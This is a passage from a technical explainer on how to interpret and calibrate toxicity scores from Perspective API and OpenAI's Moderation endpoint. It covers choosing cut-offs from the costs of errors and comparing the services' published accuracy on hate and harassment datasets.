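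The correction makes the strong assumption that toxic comments have the same spread of scores everywhere, that harmless ones do too, and that only the proportion of toxic comments changes. This is plausible for a disease, which causes much the same symptoms whether few people have it or many, but it may not hold for comments. During an election, a news site may get more toxic comments and also more heated but harmless ones, which score higher than harmless comments about gardening. A score of 0.7 is then weaker evidence of toxicity than it was in Jigsaw's balanced set, and even the corrected probability is too high.

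Wu and Resnick suspect that the assumption does not suit social media, where the words of a comment cause readers to see it as toxic, not the other way round. They found some evidence for this when Perspective changed in May 2022. Estimates that relied on the assumption dropped sharply right away, although people on three platforms had surely not all become more polite that week. Estimates that carried over the calibration curve changed little.

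A wrong assumption causes smaller errors when the classifier is better. Wu and Resnick simulated data in which the spread of scores within each class changed but the calibration curve stayed the same. With a strong classifier, a method that wrongly assumed the spread was stable estimated that 63 percent of items were positive, close to the true 60 percent. With a weak classifier, it estimated 98 percent when the true share was 33 percent. Perspective, with a ROC AUC of about 0.9 on tweets, is closer to the strong classifier, so the table above is probably a fair rough guide, and certainly a better one than the raw score. But using the table also requires a base rate, which has to be estimated by labeling a sample of comments. Someone who has labeled a sample can often fit a calibration curve directly instead of using the formula.

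### What OpenAI says its scores mean

OpenAI has changed how it describes the scores over the years. Its older documentation, as quoted in a forum thread titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, called them the model's confidence and warned that they "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The warning was sensible because OpenAI had deliberately filled the first model's training data with likely violations, and training on many violations tends to make a model overestimate how likely they are in later text.

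In September 2024 the company reversed this for omni-moderation. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a post on its developer forum, says that the scores are now "designed to represent the probability" of a violation. The stated benefit was that developers' cut-offs should work much the same with later models. The announcement on the company's website claims only that the new scores improve on the old ones. Neither contains a reliability diagram or an ECE.

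The current guide no longer mentions probability. OpenAI again describes each score as the model's confidence, and warns that because it plans to keep upgrading the model, policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Here "recalibration" means that developers may have to adjust their own rules, so OpenAI is not withdrawing the 2024 claim. But the warning is hard to reconcile with the promise that cut-offs would carry over.

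OpenAI's scores for a single text also cannot always be the probabilities that the text fits the company's published category definitions. Under those definitions, all threatening harassment is also harassment, so a text should never be more likely to be threatening harassment than harassment. But in the forum post's sample response, for the text "I want to kill them!" with a photo of a crowd, harassment scores 0.298 and threatening harassment 0.631. A developer who replied to the post tried another input and got 0.880 for hate and 0.921 for threatening hate. Each category could still be well calibrated on average over many texts, or OpenAI's annotators may treat the categories as alternatives.

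The same developer compared the old and new models on that input. The harassment score rose from 0.462 to 0.893, while the score for graphic violence fell from 0.464 to 0.176. The new scores are evidently on a different scale, but one text is not enough to tell whether they are better calibrated.

A brief search found no independent calibration test of OpenAI's endpoint. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured expected calibration error (ECE) for a range of guard models and used a dataset that OpenAI had published with its first moderation model. But it excluded all commercial moderation services because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

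Even if OpenAI's calibration is excellent, it can only be right for material like the material the company used, and OpenAI has not said what that was. If the base rate there was c, the correction becomes

odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − c) / c].

Suppose OpenAI calibrated the hate score on traffic in which 1 percent of texts were hateful, and a forum uses it on posts of which 5 percent are hateful. Under the same assumption, a score of 0.7 would then mean a chance of about 92 percent. Moderators who read it as 70 percent would underestimate the chance that a post is hateful, which is the opposite of the problem with Perspective. Without knowing c, they can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

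### Repairing the scores

Users can correct the calibration without access to the model. They label a sample of their own texts, fit a curve that maps each score to the share of texts labeled toxic at that score, and apply the curve to all later scores.

Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve,

P(toxic | s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βs)),

choosing α and β so that the labels in the sample become as likely as possible. This is ordinary logistic regression with the score as the only input. Wu and Resnick used it for their Perspective curves. With just two numbers to estimate it needs few labels, but it fits badly if the true curve has some other shape.

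Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of toxicity. Suppose 30 percent of the comments scored between 0.6 and 0.7 are toxic, but only 20 percent of those between 0.7 and 0.8. The method treats this reversal as noise and merges the two groups, giving both 25 percent if they are the same size. The resulting steps can follow any rising shape, though with few labels they may reflect chance. Vidgen and colleagues compared isotonic regression with a smooth, flexible curve that included a margin of error and got similar results.

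They then tested the repair by fitting a curve to 80 percent of their tweets and applying it to the rest. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not), fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Predicting 50 percent for every tweet would also give a Brier score of 0.25, so the raw scores were no better than that as probabilities. But much of the gain may have come from adjusting the predictions to reflect how rare toxic tweets were. Individual annotators had called between 1 and 10 percent of the tweets toxic. If the majority vote was in that range, predicting the overall share for every tweet would also have given a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.09.

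Their curve became more precise with more labels, but the gains were slowing by 1,000 labels. They suggest concentrating further labeling on scores between about 0.5 and 0.8, where the curve was least certain and the annotators disagreed most.

A still simpler repair is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number, T. With T = 6, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.68. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applied it to four general-purpose language models working as content moderators, fitting T on half the data and testing on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 3.5 to 6, such as from 0.198 to 0.035 for Mistral-7B. Temperature scaling would not suit Perspective, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and far fewer than half of the comments with that score may be toxic. The base-rate correction instead shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount, about −2.9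 at a base rate of 5 percent, without rescaling it.

None of these methods makes a classifier better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. If Perspective gives a harmless joke 0.8 and a veiled threat 0.4, any curve that rises with the score will still give the joke the higher value. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive β both preserve the order exactly, so ROC AUC stays the same. Isotonic regression can give the two comments the same value, which may change ROC AUC slightly, but it can't rank the threat above the joke. Doing that would require information about the two texts that the original score doesn't capture.

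A site that recalibrates its scores also has to change its cut-off to keep flagging the same comments. In the imaginary sample, a cut-off of 0.7 on the raw scores flags 100 comments, 43 of them toxic. On the recalibrated scores, the same cut-off flags only 40, 28 of them toxic. The site would have to lower the cut-off to 0.25 to flag the original 100.

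## What changes when the cut-off is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9?

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 produces fewer wrongful flags but more misses, because comments that score between the two values are no longer flagged. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If the score is a calibrated probability, the best cut-off can be calculated from the relative harm of the two errors.

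### From costs to a cut-off

Take a comment that is harmful with probability p. A site that flags it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and each wrongful flag costs C_fp. A site that lets it through is wrong with probability p, and each miss costs C_fn. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn,

which is the same as

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

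In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general version of this rule. The losses from errors can be in money, time or distress, and only their ratio matters.

| Cut-off | Cost of a wrongful flag, compared with a miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | One ninth |
| 0.5 | The same |
| 0.7 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 9 times |
| 0.95 | 19 times |

A site that uses 0.9 accepts up to nine missed toxic comments to avoid one wrongful flag. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it.

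How serious an error is depends on what the site does with a flag. A wrongful ban is serious, while a pop-up asking "are you sure?" delays a harmless commenter by a few seconds, so the pop-up should have a much lower cut-off. The kind of harm also matters, because missing a threat is worse than missing a swear word. Elkan makes a similar point about credit cards. A missed fraud costs more when the payment is larger, so a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

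Even correct flags have a cost if they send comments to a moderator, because reading a comment takes the same time whether or not it is harmful. Suppose a site can publish a comment, remove it or pay m for a review by a moderator who is always right. Publishing is cheaper than review when p is below m / C_fn, and removal is cheaper than review when p is above 1 − m / C_fp. If a review costs 1, a miss 10 and a wrongful removal 20, the site should publish comments below 0.1, remove those above 0.95 and review the rest. The range sent for review widens as reviews get cheaper, and it includes every comment if reviews are free.

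### What breaks when the score is not calibrated

The formula requires a probability, and a raw Perspective score usually isn't one. On the British election tweets that Vidgen and colleagues labeled, a score of 0.7 meant about a 20 percent chance of abuse. If a site considers a wrongful flag 2.3 times as bad as a miss and therefore sets its cut-off at 0.7, it will flag tweets that have only about a 20 percent chance of being abusive. That makes sense only if a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, so the site has unintentionally reversed its priorities.

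If 5 percent of comments are toxic and the scores are calibrated for an even split, the base-rate correction implies that a site that wants a 70 percent chance of toxicity needs a raw cut-off of about 0.978, and one that wants 90 percent needs about 0.994. These cut-offs differ by less than 0.02, but the first suits a site that considers a wrongful flag 2.3 times as bad as a miss, and the second suits one that considers it 9 times as bad.

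Elkan suggests a method for classifiers that rank examples well but give poor probabilities. The user works out the target probability from how serious each kind of error is, then uses labeled data to find the score that corresponds to it. This takes the same kind of labeled sample as recalibration, but the user only has to estimate one point on the calibration curve accurately.

### Jigsaw's advice for different uses

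Jigsaw recommended different cut-offs for different uses, according to ModsysML's copy of its documentation. It suggested that social scientists studying harassment experiment with 0.7 or 0.9, which it called similar to typical moderation. For filtering machine-learning training data, it recommended 0.9 or 0.95, because lower cut-offs increase the potential for bias. A low cut-off removes more harmless text, and if much of that text is by or about particular groups, a model trained on the rest will learn less about them.

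The advice for publishers depends on how many moderators they have. A site with only a few might publish comments that score below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A publisher that can review every comment might spend extra time on those that score between 0.3 and 0.7, where Jigsaw considered the model uncertain.

Holding comments that score 0.9 or higher makes sense for a small team even if the scores are not calibrated, because the team sees the highest-ranked comments first and can adjust the cut-off until the queue is manageable. The advice about the middle band, however, does depend on calibration. If 5 percent of comments are toxic, those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 have only a 2 to 11 percent chance of being toxic after the base-rate correction. Comments that are about as likely to be toxic as not score closer to 0.95, so a team that concentrates on the middle band will mostly be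 reviewing harmless comments.

Jigsaw also said that Perspective was not intended for fully automated moderation and that sites need people to catch its mistakes. Conversation AI gives the same advice, saying that "the models make too many errors".

### How 0.7 became a convention

Jigsaw's guidance is the most likely source of the 0.7 convention. Jigsaw used 0.7 as the lower of its two values for harassment research, as the top of the range of uncertain scores, and as the starting point in an example about studying false positives. It gave no error rates for any cut-off and told researchers to experiment.

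Researchers have generally used cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that some threshold guidance came from tests, and cite two 2020 papers by Hua and colleagues on tweets to American political candidates. But those tests covered particular datasets and tasks, and Hartmann and colleagues say that in practice each study made its own undocumented choice. They describe 0.7 as ad hoc and often unreported.

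Researchers then used the cut-off in training data and benchmarks. They labeled texts as toxic or harmless with a cut-off such as 0.7, trained new classifiers on those labels and evaluated the results with Perspective again. Anyone who wanted to compare results with earlier work had a good reason to keep the same cut-off, even if it didn't suit their texts.

Forum software mostly uses higher values. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a commenter whose comment scores above Coral's default of 0.8 gets a warning and can rewrite it. If the new version also scores above 0.8, it stays hidden until a moderator accepts or rejects it.

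Discourse, another maker of forum software, suggests about 0.85 for warning people before they post and 0.9 for flagging posts to moderators. This fits the cost formula, since an unnecessary warning does less harm than an unnecessary flag. A cut-off of 0.7 on one attribute can be more lenient than 0.9 on another. Discourse considers 0.7 reasonable for the severe toxicity attribute because that model gives friendly swearing lower scores. Its example is an obscene way of telling a friend "I love you, man", which the ordinary toxicity model would flag at the plugin's default settings but the severe toxicity model would not.

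### OpenAI's unpublished cut-offs

Neither OpenAI's guide nor its June 2026 document for developers gives the cut-offs behind the flags. The June document also reports no precision or recall, so a developer who relies on the flags doesn't know how often they are wrong.

A few published responses narrow down the endpoint's cut-offs. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes an image that the endpoint flagged for violence with a score of 0.350, so the cut-off for violence was no higher than that. The war film example in OpenAI's guide shows that the cut-off for graphic violence is above 0.377. Both responses include the illicit categories, so they come from omni-moderation, which has only one dated version. Unless OpenAI changed the cut-offs without changing the version, the endpoint uses different cut-offs for different categories.

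A score of 0.5 has no special status, so the Moderation Endpoint can flag a text or image that scores below it. If the violence score is a calibrated probability, a cut-off of 0.350 would mean that OpenAI considers a miss about 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful flag. That is plausible for a company protecting its own services, but it may not suit a publisher of horror novels. The forum reply suggests that OpenAI adjusted the cut-offs by hand after testing, or decided how much risk to tolerate in each category, but OpenAI has confirmed neither.

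The user who posted the image asked whether to ignore flags with scores below 0.5, and whether a sexual score of 0.5 means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. Ignoring those flags is reasonable if the site's operators mind false alarms more than OpenAI does, although the user should test this on labeled images to see which violations get through. A sexual score of 0.5 doesn't indicate either kind of image, because the score measures how likely a violation is, not how explicit the image is.

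Some developers add their own limits to OpenAI's. By default, the Mozilla.ai tool described in *OpenAI Moderation* also rejects any text with a category score above 0.5, even if OpenAI did not flag it. An example in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* first checks OpenAI's flag and then whether the violence score is above 0.5. If OpenAI's cut-off for violence is 0.350 or lower for text as well as images, the second check will never catch any text that the flag missed. An extra limit of 0.5 makes a difference only in categories where OpenAI's own cut-off is higher.

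Developers can estimate the hidden cut-offs by logging scores and flags, because each category's cut-off lies between its highest unflagged score and its lowest flagged score. The estimate applies only to the model version that produced the log. In *Moderations endpoint result is not flagged True as expected*, a thread about an earlier model, a user guessed that the cut-off for violence was about 0.95. If that was right, the cut-off has since fallen by more than half.

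### German newspaper comments at three cut-offs

*Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested both services on comments from German newspapers, including the Frankfurter Rundschau. The test set had 1,592 comments, of which 329 (20.7 percent) were hate speech. Twelve annotators, including professional moderators, labeled the comments with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61). The definition of hate speech was broad and included insults, threats and vulgar or offensive language.

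The researchers used the June 2024 versions of the services. OpenAI's model then had eleven categories and was a predecessor of omni-moderation, so the results do not apply to the current model. A comment counted as hateful if OpenAI's overall flag was "true". For Perspective, the researchers took the highest of six attribute scores and tried cut-offs of 0.38, 0.5 and 0.8. They also asked the language model GPT-4o (version 2024-05-13) for a yes or no, giving it the dataset's definition and zero, one or four examples. They ran every test three times and averaged the results.

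| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.38 | 45.2% | 46.8% | 0.460 |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 58.8% | 27.7% | 0.375 |
| Perspective, 0.8 | 85.7% | 1.8% | 0.036 |
| OpenAI's overall flag | 37.7% | 70.3% | 0.491 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 52.1% | 68.5% | 0.592 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 46.6% | 77.0% | 0.581 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 51.0% | 69.2% | 0.587 |

At 0.8, Perspective flagged seven comments, six of them hateful, and missed the other 323 hateful comments. The researchers did not test 0.7, but raising a cut-off cannot increase recall, so recall at 0.7 must have been between 1.8 and 27.7 percent. A newspaper that used the conventional cut-off of 0.7 would have missed at least 72 percent of the hateful comments.

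Perspective's scores were much closer to the actual share of hateful comments here than on the British tweets, perhaps because hate was common in this set and the definition was broad. The published percentages imply that about 34 percent of the comments scoring between 0.38 and 0.5 were hateful, as were about 57 percent of those between 0.5 and 0.8. The larger problem was that more than half of the hateful comments scored below 0.38, where no ordinary cut-off would catch them. Recall may also be low partly because Perspective returned errors for some comments in dialect when a request did not name the language, and those comments then counted as not hateful. It is unclear whether the published figures include such cases.

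The table below uses the same counts to compare weighted errors. The less serious error always has a weight of 1, and the numbers for Perspective at 0.38 and 0.5 and for GPT-4o are approximate.

| Rule | Wrongful flags | Misses | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a miss costs 4 | Cost if a wrongful flag costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.38 | 187 | 175 | 362 | 887 | 923 |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 64 | 238 | 302 | 1,016 | 494 |
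| Perspective, 0.8 | 1 | 323 | 324 | 1,293 | 327 |
| OpenAI's overall flag | 383 | 98 | 481 | 775 | 1,630 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 207 | 104 | 311 | 623 | 932 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 329 | 329 | 1,316 | 329 |

The best of the three Perspective cut-offs depends on how bad a wrongful flag is compared with a miss, and each is best in one column of the table. If a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a miss, 0.8 is best, but hardly better than switching Perspective off. If the two errors are equally bad, OpenAI's flag does worse than flagging nothing, and Perspective at 0.5 does about as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4o is clearly ahead only if misses are worse than wrongful flags. They were worse for the newspapers' moderators, who read every comment anyway and mainly wanted to avoid overlooking hate. Weber and colleagues therefore ranked the classifiers with a measure that favors recall, and GPT-4o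 with one example came first.

The comparison favors GPT-4o in one respect, because it was given the dataset's definition of hate speech, while Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint applied their own. OpenAI's overall flag also covers sexual content and self-harm, so some of the endpoint's 383 "wrongful" flags may be correct under OpenAI's policy.

Some labels were also doubtful. The researchers rechecked about 313 comments on which GPT-4o disagreed with the original label. Three people relabeled them without seeing the earlier labels, and their majority vote changed 201, mostly from harmless to hateful. On the corrected set, F1 rose to 0.755 for GPT-4o without examples, 0.601 for OpenAI and 0.607 for Perspective at a cut-off of 0.38. At 0.8, Perspective still found only 1.5 percent of the hateful comments. Because the recheck covered only GPT-4o's apparent mistakes, it could improve GPT-4o's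 results but hardly worsen them, as the researchers acknowledge. The corrected results are therefore weak evidence for GPT-4o's lead, but better evidence that human labels can be wrong often enough to change the order of OpenAI and Perspective.

### Why the highest attribute raises false positives

Weber and colleagues flagged a comment if any of six attributes reached the cut-off. ThemeHouse's *Google Perspective Integration Options* describes a forum add-on that works the same way, with a single threshold for all enabled attributes. Its list of attributes includes flirtation.

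Enabling another attribute can add flags but never removes one, so the false positive rate can only rise or stay the same. Suppose each of six attributes, used alone, would flag 5 percent of harmless comments. If all six were wrong about the same comments, the combined rate would still be 5 percent. If their mistakes were independent, it would be

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶ = 0.265,

or 26.5 percent, and if no two attributes were ever wrong about the same comment, it would be 30 percent. Perspective's attributes overlap, since most insults are also toxic, so the real figure is probably well below 26.5 percent but above 5.

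Recall rises for the same reason, so the rule has an effect similar to lowering the cut-off. But the extra flags are often poor evidence of the harm the site cares about. A site looking for hate gains little from flagging comments with high profanity scores, many of which will come from friends swearing about a football result. The highest of several scores is also more likely than a typical score to be an overestimate. Even if each attribute's scores are well calibrated, a site can't treat the highest score as the probability of hate.

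A site can avoid most of this by using only the attributes that match its rules and setting a separate cut-off for each. If it flags comments by their highest score, it should choose the cut-off by testing the combined rule on labeled comments. With six independent attributes, each could flag at most 0.85 percent of harmless comments to keep the combined rate at 5 percent.

### When no cut-off works

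A different cut-off can't help much if the classifier ranks the texts badly. In *Incivility or Invalidity?*, Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgments of political incivility. The highest F1 at any cut-off was 0.33, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

With an F1 of 0.33, a cut-off that catches half of the uncivil tweets has a precision of about 25 percent, so about three in four flagged tweets are civil. F1 also depends on the base rate, which is the share of tweets that are uncivil. A cut-off of 0 flags every tweet and gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the base rate. Since no cut-off did better than 0.33, at most about a fifth of the tweets were uncivil. The low F1 is therefore partly due to the rarity of uncivil tweets, but anyone measuring incivility in Congress has to work with that base rate.

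Perspective probably did badly because political incivility is different from toxicity. A politician can question an opponent's loyalty to the country without using a rude word. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) found a similar problem with television news. Perspective's scores rose with human ratings of incivility only in the most uncivil segments, mostly those from Fox. It missed the subtler, snarky comments on MSNBC and wrongly rated PBS as significantly more uncivil than MSNBC. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for segments and 0.29 for whole transcripts. Lowering the cut-off to catch the snarky comments would also flag a lot of ordinary talk.

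*Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) chose its cut-off more carefully than most studies. It measured incivility in American legislators' posts with Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, and set the cut-off at 0.82 after labeling posts by hand. At that cut-off, 24,242 posts, or 0.8 percent of those on Twitter, counted as uncivil. Choosing a cut-off this way is better than borrowing 0.7, but the count still misses politely worded incivility because the classifier measures toxicity.

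### Setting a cut-off on one's own data

A site or researcher can choose a cut-off using a few thousand labeled texts. For Perspective, which is about to close, this is mainly useful for interpreting stored scores, but the same steps work for OpenAI's endpoint or any other classifier that returns a score.

1. Draw a random sample of the texts that the classifier will score in practice. Texts that users reported or that contain slurs are easier to collect, but they make precision look too high and leave out the hate that nobody noticed. If harmful texts are rare, sample equal numbers from each band of scores, as Vidgen and colleagues did, and weight each text by how many it represents. Include the lowest band, because most misses may be there. Suppose 90,000 comments score below 0.1 and people label 300 of them. Even if none of the 300 is harmful, there could still be up to about 900 harmful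 comments in that band.

2. Have several people label each text under the site's own rules, without seeing the scores. Keep the individual votes as well as the majority label, and let people mark texts that they can't judge without context. When four experienced annotators went back over 91 of the German comments, they marked between 18 and 45 of them as lacking enough context.

3. For each possible cut-off, count the wrongful flags and misses and plot precision against recall. If the curve is poor everywhere, as it was for the congressional tweets, choose a different attribute or classifier instead of a different cut-off.

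4. Decide how bad each error is, given what the site will do with a flag. It often helps to ask moderators how many harmless comments they would be willing to hold up in order to catch one harmful one. Then choose the cut-off with the lowest total cost. scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, has a tool that searches for the cheapest cut-off once the user has stated the costs. Compare the result with flagging nothing and flagging everything.

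5. Estimate the uncertainty. In a random sample of 2,000 texts with 5 percent harmful, recall rests on only 100 texts, so an estimate of 80 percent could be off by about 8 points either way. Choose the cut-off on one half of the sample and measure its errors on the other half, because the best cut-off on a small sample owes something to luck. Drawing new samples from the labeled texts at random, with repeats, and choosing a cut-off on each shows how stable the choice is. If the answers range from 0.6 to 0.85, the data can't settle whether 0.7 is better than 0.8.

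6. Record the service, version, query date, attribute and cut-off, and check the results regularly on newly labeled texts. A change of language or model version calls for a new check. It also helps to rescore a fixed set of texts from time to time, but small differences don't necessarily mean an update. In the German study, OpenAI's wrongful flags varied between 382 and 384 in three runs on the same comments.

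A single cut-off may still suit some readers badly. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that tuning Perspective to individual users improved accuracy by 86 percent on average over one setting for everyone. A site that hides comments only for the person reading them could let each reader choose a cut-off, but a site that deletes comments has to use the same one for everybody.

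## How accurate are they on hate and harassment?

Perspective's accuracy on hate ranges from very good on comments that Jigsaw itself published to poor on random tweets. OpenAI's older models were more consistent across public datasets but never matched Perspective's best results. Nearly all the available figures for omni-moderation, the current model, come from OpenAI.

### The providers' own figures

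OpenAI's June 2026 document for developers gives one AUPRC per category, from tests the company ran when it released omni-moderation in September 2024. The AUPRC is 0.790 for hate, 0.832 for harassment, 0.711 for threatening hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment, the lowest of the thirteen categories. These figures mean little without the base rates, which the document doesn't give.

OpenAI says it tested the model on a set of public texts and several outside datasets, but it doesn't say which data produced which figure. It links to the set of 1,680 texts it released with its 2022 paper. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) counts 522 of these texts, or 31 percent, as harmful in some way. At most 31 percent are therefore hateful, so random guessing would give an AUPRC for hate of at most 0.31.

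This set can't be the source of every figure. According to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, it has labels for only eight categories. Threatening harassment, both illicit categories and two of the three self-harm categories are missing. OpenAI must have added labels or used other data for those five, so the base rate behind the 0.637 is unknown.

The missing base rates matter a lot in practice. Suppose that at some cut-off omni-moderation has both a precision and a recall of 79 percent for hate on the test set. OpenAI's published figure is compatible with a test set that is 31 percent hateful or one that is 10 percent hateful. In the first case, the false positive rate at that cut-off is 9.4 percent, and precision on a forum where 5 percent of posts are hateful would be only 31 percent. In the second, the false positive rate is 2.3 percent, and precision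 on the same forum would be 64 percent.

Jigsaw reports a different measure, ROC AUC. Its model cards, which describe a model and its limits, give Perspective a score of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out data, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025). Held-out data are texts set aside before training to test whether a model has learned more than its training examples, but they usually come from the same sources as those examples and have the same kind of labels. A ROC AUC of 0.97 also can't be compared with an AUPRC of 0.79, because a classifier can have both on the same texts if hate is rare enough.

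### OpenAI's 2022 comparison with Perspective

Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's first moderation model with Perspective in 2022. Both classifiers have since changed, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much measured accuracy depends on the test set. The figures below are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

| Test data | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
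| OpenAI's test set, hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's test set, harassment | 0.390 | 0.619 |
| Jigsaw's comments, identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| Jigsaw's comments, insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw's comments, toxicity | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Tweets from TweetEval, hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| Posts from Stormfront, hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

OpenAI's model did better on OpenAI's labels, and Perspective did better on most of Jigsaw's. Markov and colleagues call this unsurprising, since each model was trained on its own company's categories. They had also trained OpenAI's model on half of Jigsaw's training data, though not on the test comments.

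TweetEval (a collection of labeled tweets) and Stormfront (posts from a white supremacist forum) are more neutral tests because OpenAI had trained on neither. Its model scored higher than Perspective by 0.05 on TweetEval and 0.03 on Stormfront. The Stormfront test had only 478 texts, so that lead could easily be luck.

The comparison used Perspective's identity attack score for hate. Perspective has no harassment attribute, so Markov and colleagues used the highest of its toxicity, severe toxicity, insult and threat scores and marked the result as approximate. The gap between 0.390 and 0.619 therefore partly reflects different definitions of harassment.

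Harassment was also difficult for OpenAI's model. On production traffic, a model trained on public, synthetic and production texts reached an AUPRC of 0.84 for hate but only 0.45 for harassment. Rarer categories usually have lower AUPRCs, but harassment was more common than hate, making up 0.55 percent of texts in random samples of OpenAI's traffic, compared with 0.17 percent for hate. One likely reason for the lower score is that harassment depends more on who is writing to whom, which isn't in the model's input. OpenAI left harassment out of the first public endpoint, saying that it needed further improvement.

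If OpenAI used the same texts and labels again in 2024, omni-moderation is no better at detecting hate in this test than the 2022 model. AUPRC fell from 0.797 to 0.790 for hate and from 0.727 to 0.711 for threatening hate, but rose from 0.619 to 0.832 for harassment. OpenAI's claim of large improvements in other languages could still be true, because only about 4 percent of the 2022 test set was not in English.

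### An audit of five services in 2024

The most detailed independent comparison is the *Lost in Moderation* audit. Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and three paid services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They ran the accuracy tests between 3 March and 15 April 2024 and repeated them from 15 June to 11 July, with consistent results. Omni-moderation came out in September, so the OpenAI results are for an older model, which the paper lists as text-moderation-001.

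The audit used four English datasets. Civil Comments (comments from news sites) and HateXplain (shorter posts) contain mostly explicit abuse. ToxiGen and SBIC focus on implicit hate, which both services missed far more often.

Each service returns several scores, so the auditors chose the categories that best matched each dataset's labels and took the highest score among them. As with the German newspaper comments, taking the highest score tends to raise both recall and false positives. The paper doesn't state the cut-off used for the error rates, but it was probably 0.5, the cut-off given for a later test of individual words.

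| Dataset | Service | ROC AUC | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Perspective | 0.972 | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Civil Comments | OpenAI | 0.869 | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Civil Comments | Amazon | 0.974 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| HateXplain | Perspective | 0.702 | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| HateXplain | OpenAI | 0.873 | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| HateXplain | Amazon | 0.751 | 44.2% | 20.0% |

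On the 50,000 texts from Civil Comments, Perspective missed fewer harmful comments than OpenAI and flagged fewer harmless ones. Amazon's service had almost the same ROC AUC as Perspective, but it missed far fewer harmful comments and flagged more harmless ones. Amazon and Perspective evidently ranked the comments about equally well, and most of the difference in their errors came from where each service's cut-off fell. With a lower cut-off, Perspective could probably have come close to Amazon's error rates. OpenAI had a lower ROC AUC, which changing the cut-off wouldn't raise.

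Perspective had an advantage here because Jigsaw published Civil Comments, whose labels follow Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey of Perspective research that agreement with such labels shows that Perspective reproduces Jigsaw's way of labeling, not that it measures toxicity well. The labels also put OpenAI's endpoint at a disadvantage, because not every toxic comment is hate or harassment under OpenAI's definitions.

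On HateXplain, by contrast, OpenAI did better than Perspective. The two services flagged about the same share of harmless posts, but OpenAI missed 8.9 percent of the harmful ones and Perspective missed 20.6 percent. OpenAI's ROC AUC was about the same as on Civil Comments, while Perspective's fell from 0.972 to 0.702.

Both services flagged more than 40 percent of the HateXplain posts labeled harmless, which is too many for almost any use. Some of those labels may be wrong. Two of the auditors reread a sample of false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen and judged 10 percent of OpenAI's and 13 percent of Perspective's to be hateful. Correcting label errors at those rates would lower the false positive rates by only a few points.

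The paper describes all four datasets as evenly split between hateful and harmless texts, but its own results for HateXplain don't fit this. With harmful share b,

accuracy = b × recall + (1 − b) × (1 − false positive rate).

OpenAI's accuracy on HateXplain was 78 percent, which, given the error rates in the table, implies that about 59 percent of the posts were harmful. The figures for Perspective and Amazon give the same result. The share of harmful posts affects precision and F1 but not the error rates.

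### What happens when harmful comments are rare

The formula for precision shows what would happen if the error rates on Civil Comments stayed the same but only 5 percent of comments were harmful. For Perspective,

precision = (0.791 × 0.05) / (0.791 × 0.05 + 0.033 × 0.95) = 0.56.

| Share of harmful comments | Perspective's precision | OpenAI's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 81% |
| 5% | 56% | 19% |
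| 1% | 19% | 4% |

In a set of 10,000 comments, 500 of them harmful, Perspective would flag about 396 harmful comments and 314 harmless ones. OpenAI's older model would flag about 372 harmful comments and 1,625 harmless ones, so moderators using it would have to read almost three times as many flagged comments to find slightly fewer harmful ones.

Recall differs by less than five percentage points between the two services, and most of the difference in precision comes from their false positive rates. Amazon's service had the highest accuracy on the balanced set, but at a base rate of 5 percent its precision would be about 39 percent, well below Perspective's. The cut-off that works best on a balanced benchmark can therefore be too low for an ordinary comment section.

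With the error rates measured on HateXplain and a 5 percent base rate, precision would be only about 10 percent for OpenAI and 9 percent for Perspective. Precision would probably be higher on a typical forum, where many harmless posts don't touch on sensitive topics and should be easy to classify. The Civil Comments numbers may be too optimistic, because the auditors used only comments on which all annotators agreed, which excludes the borderline cases that a real site has to deal with.

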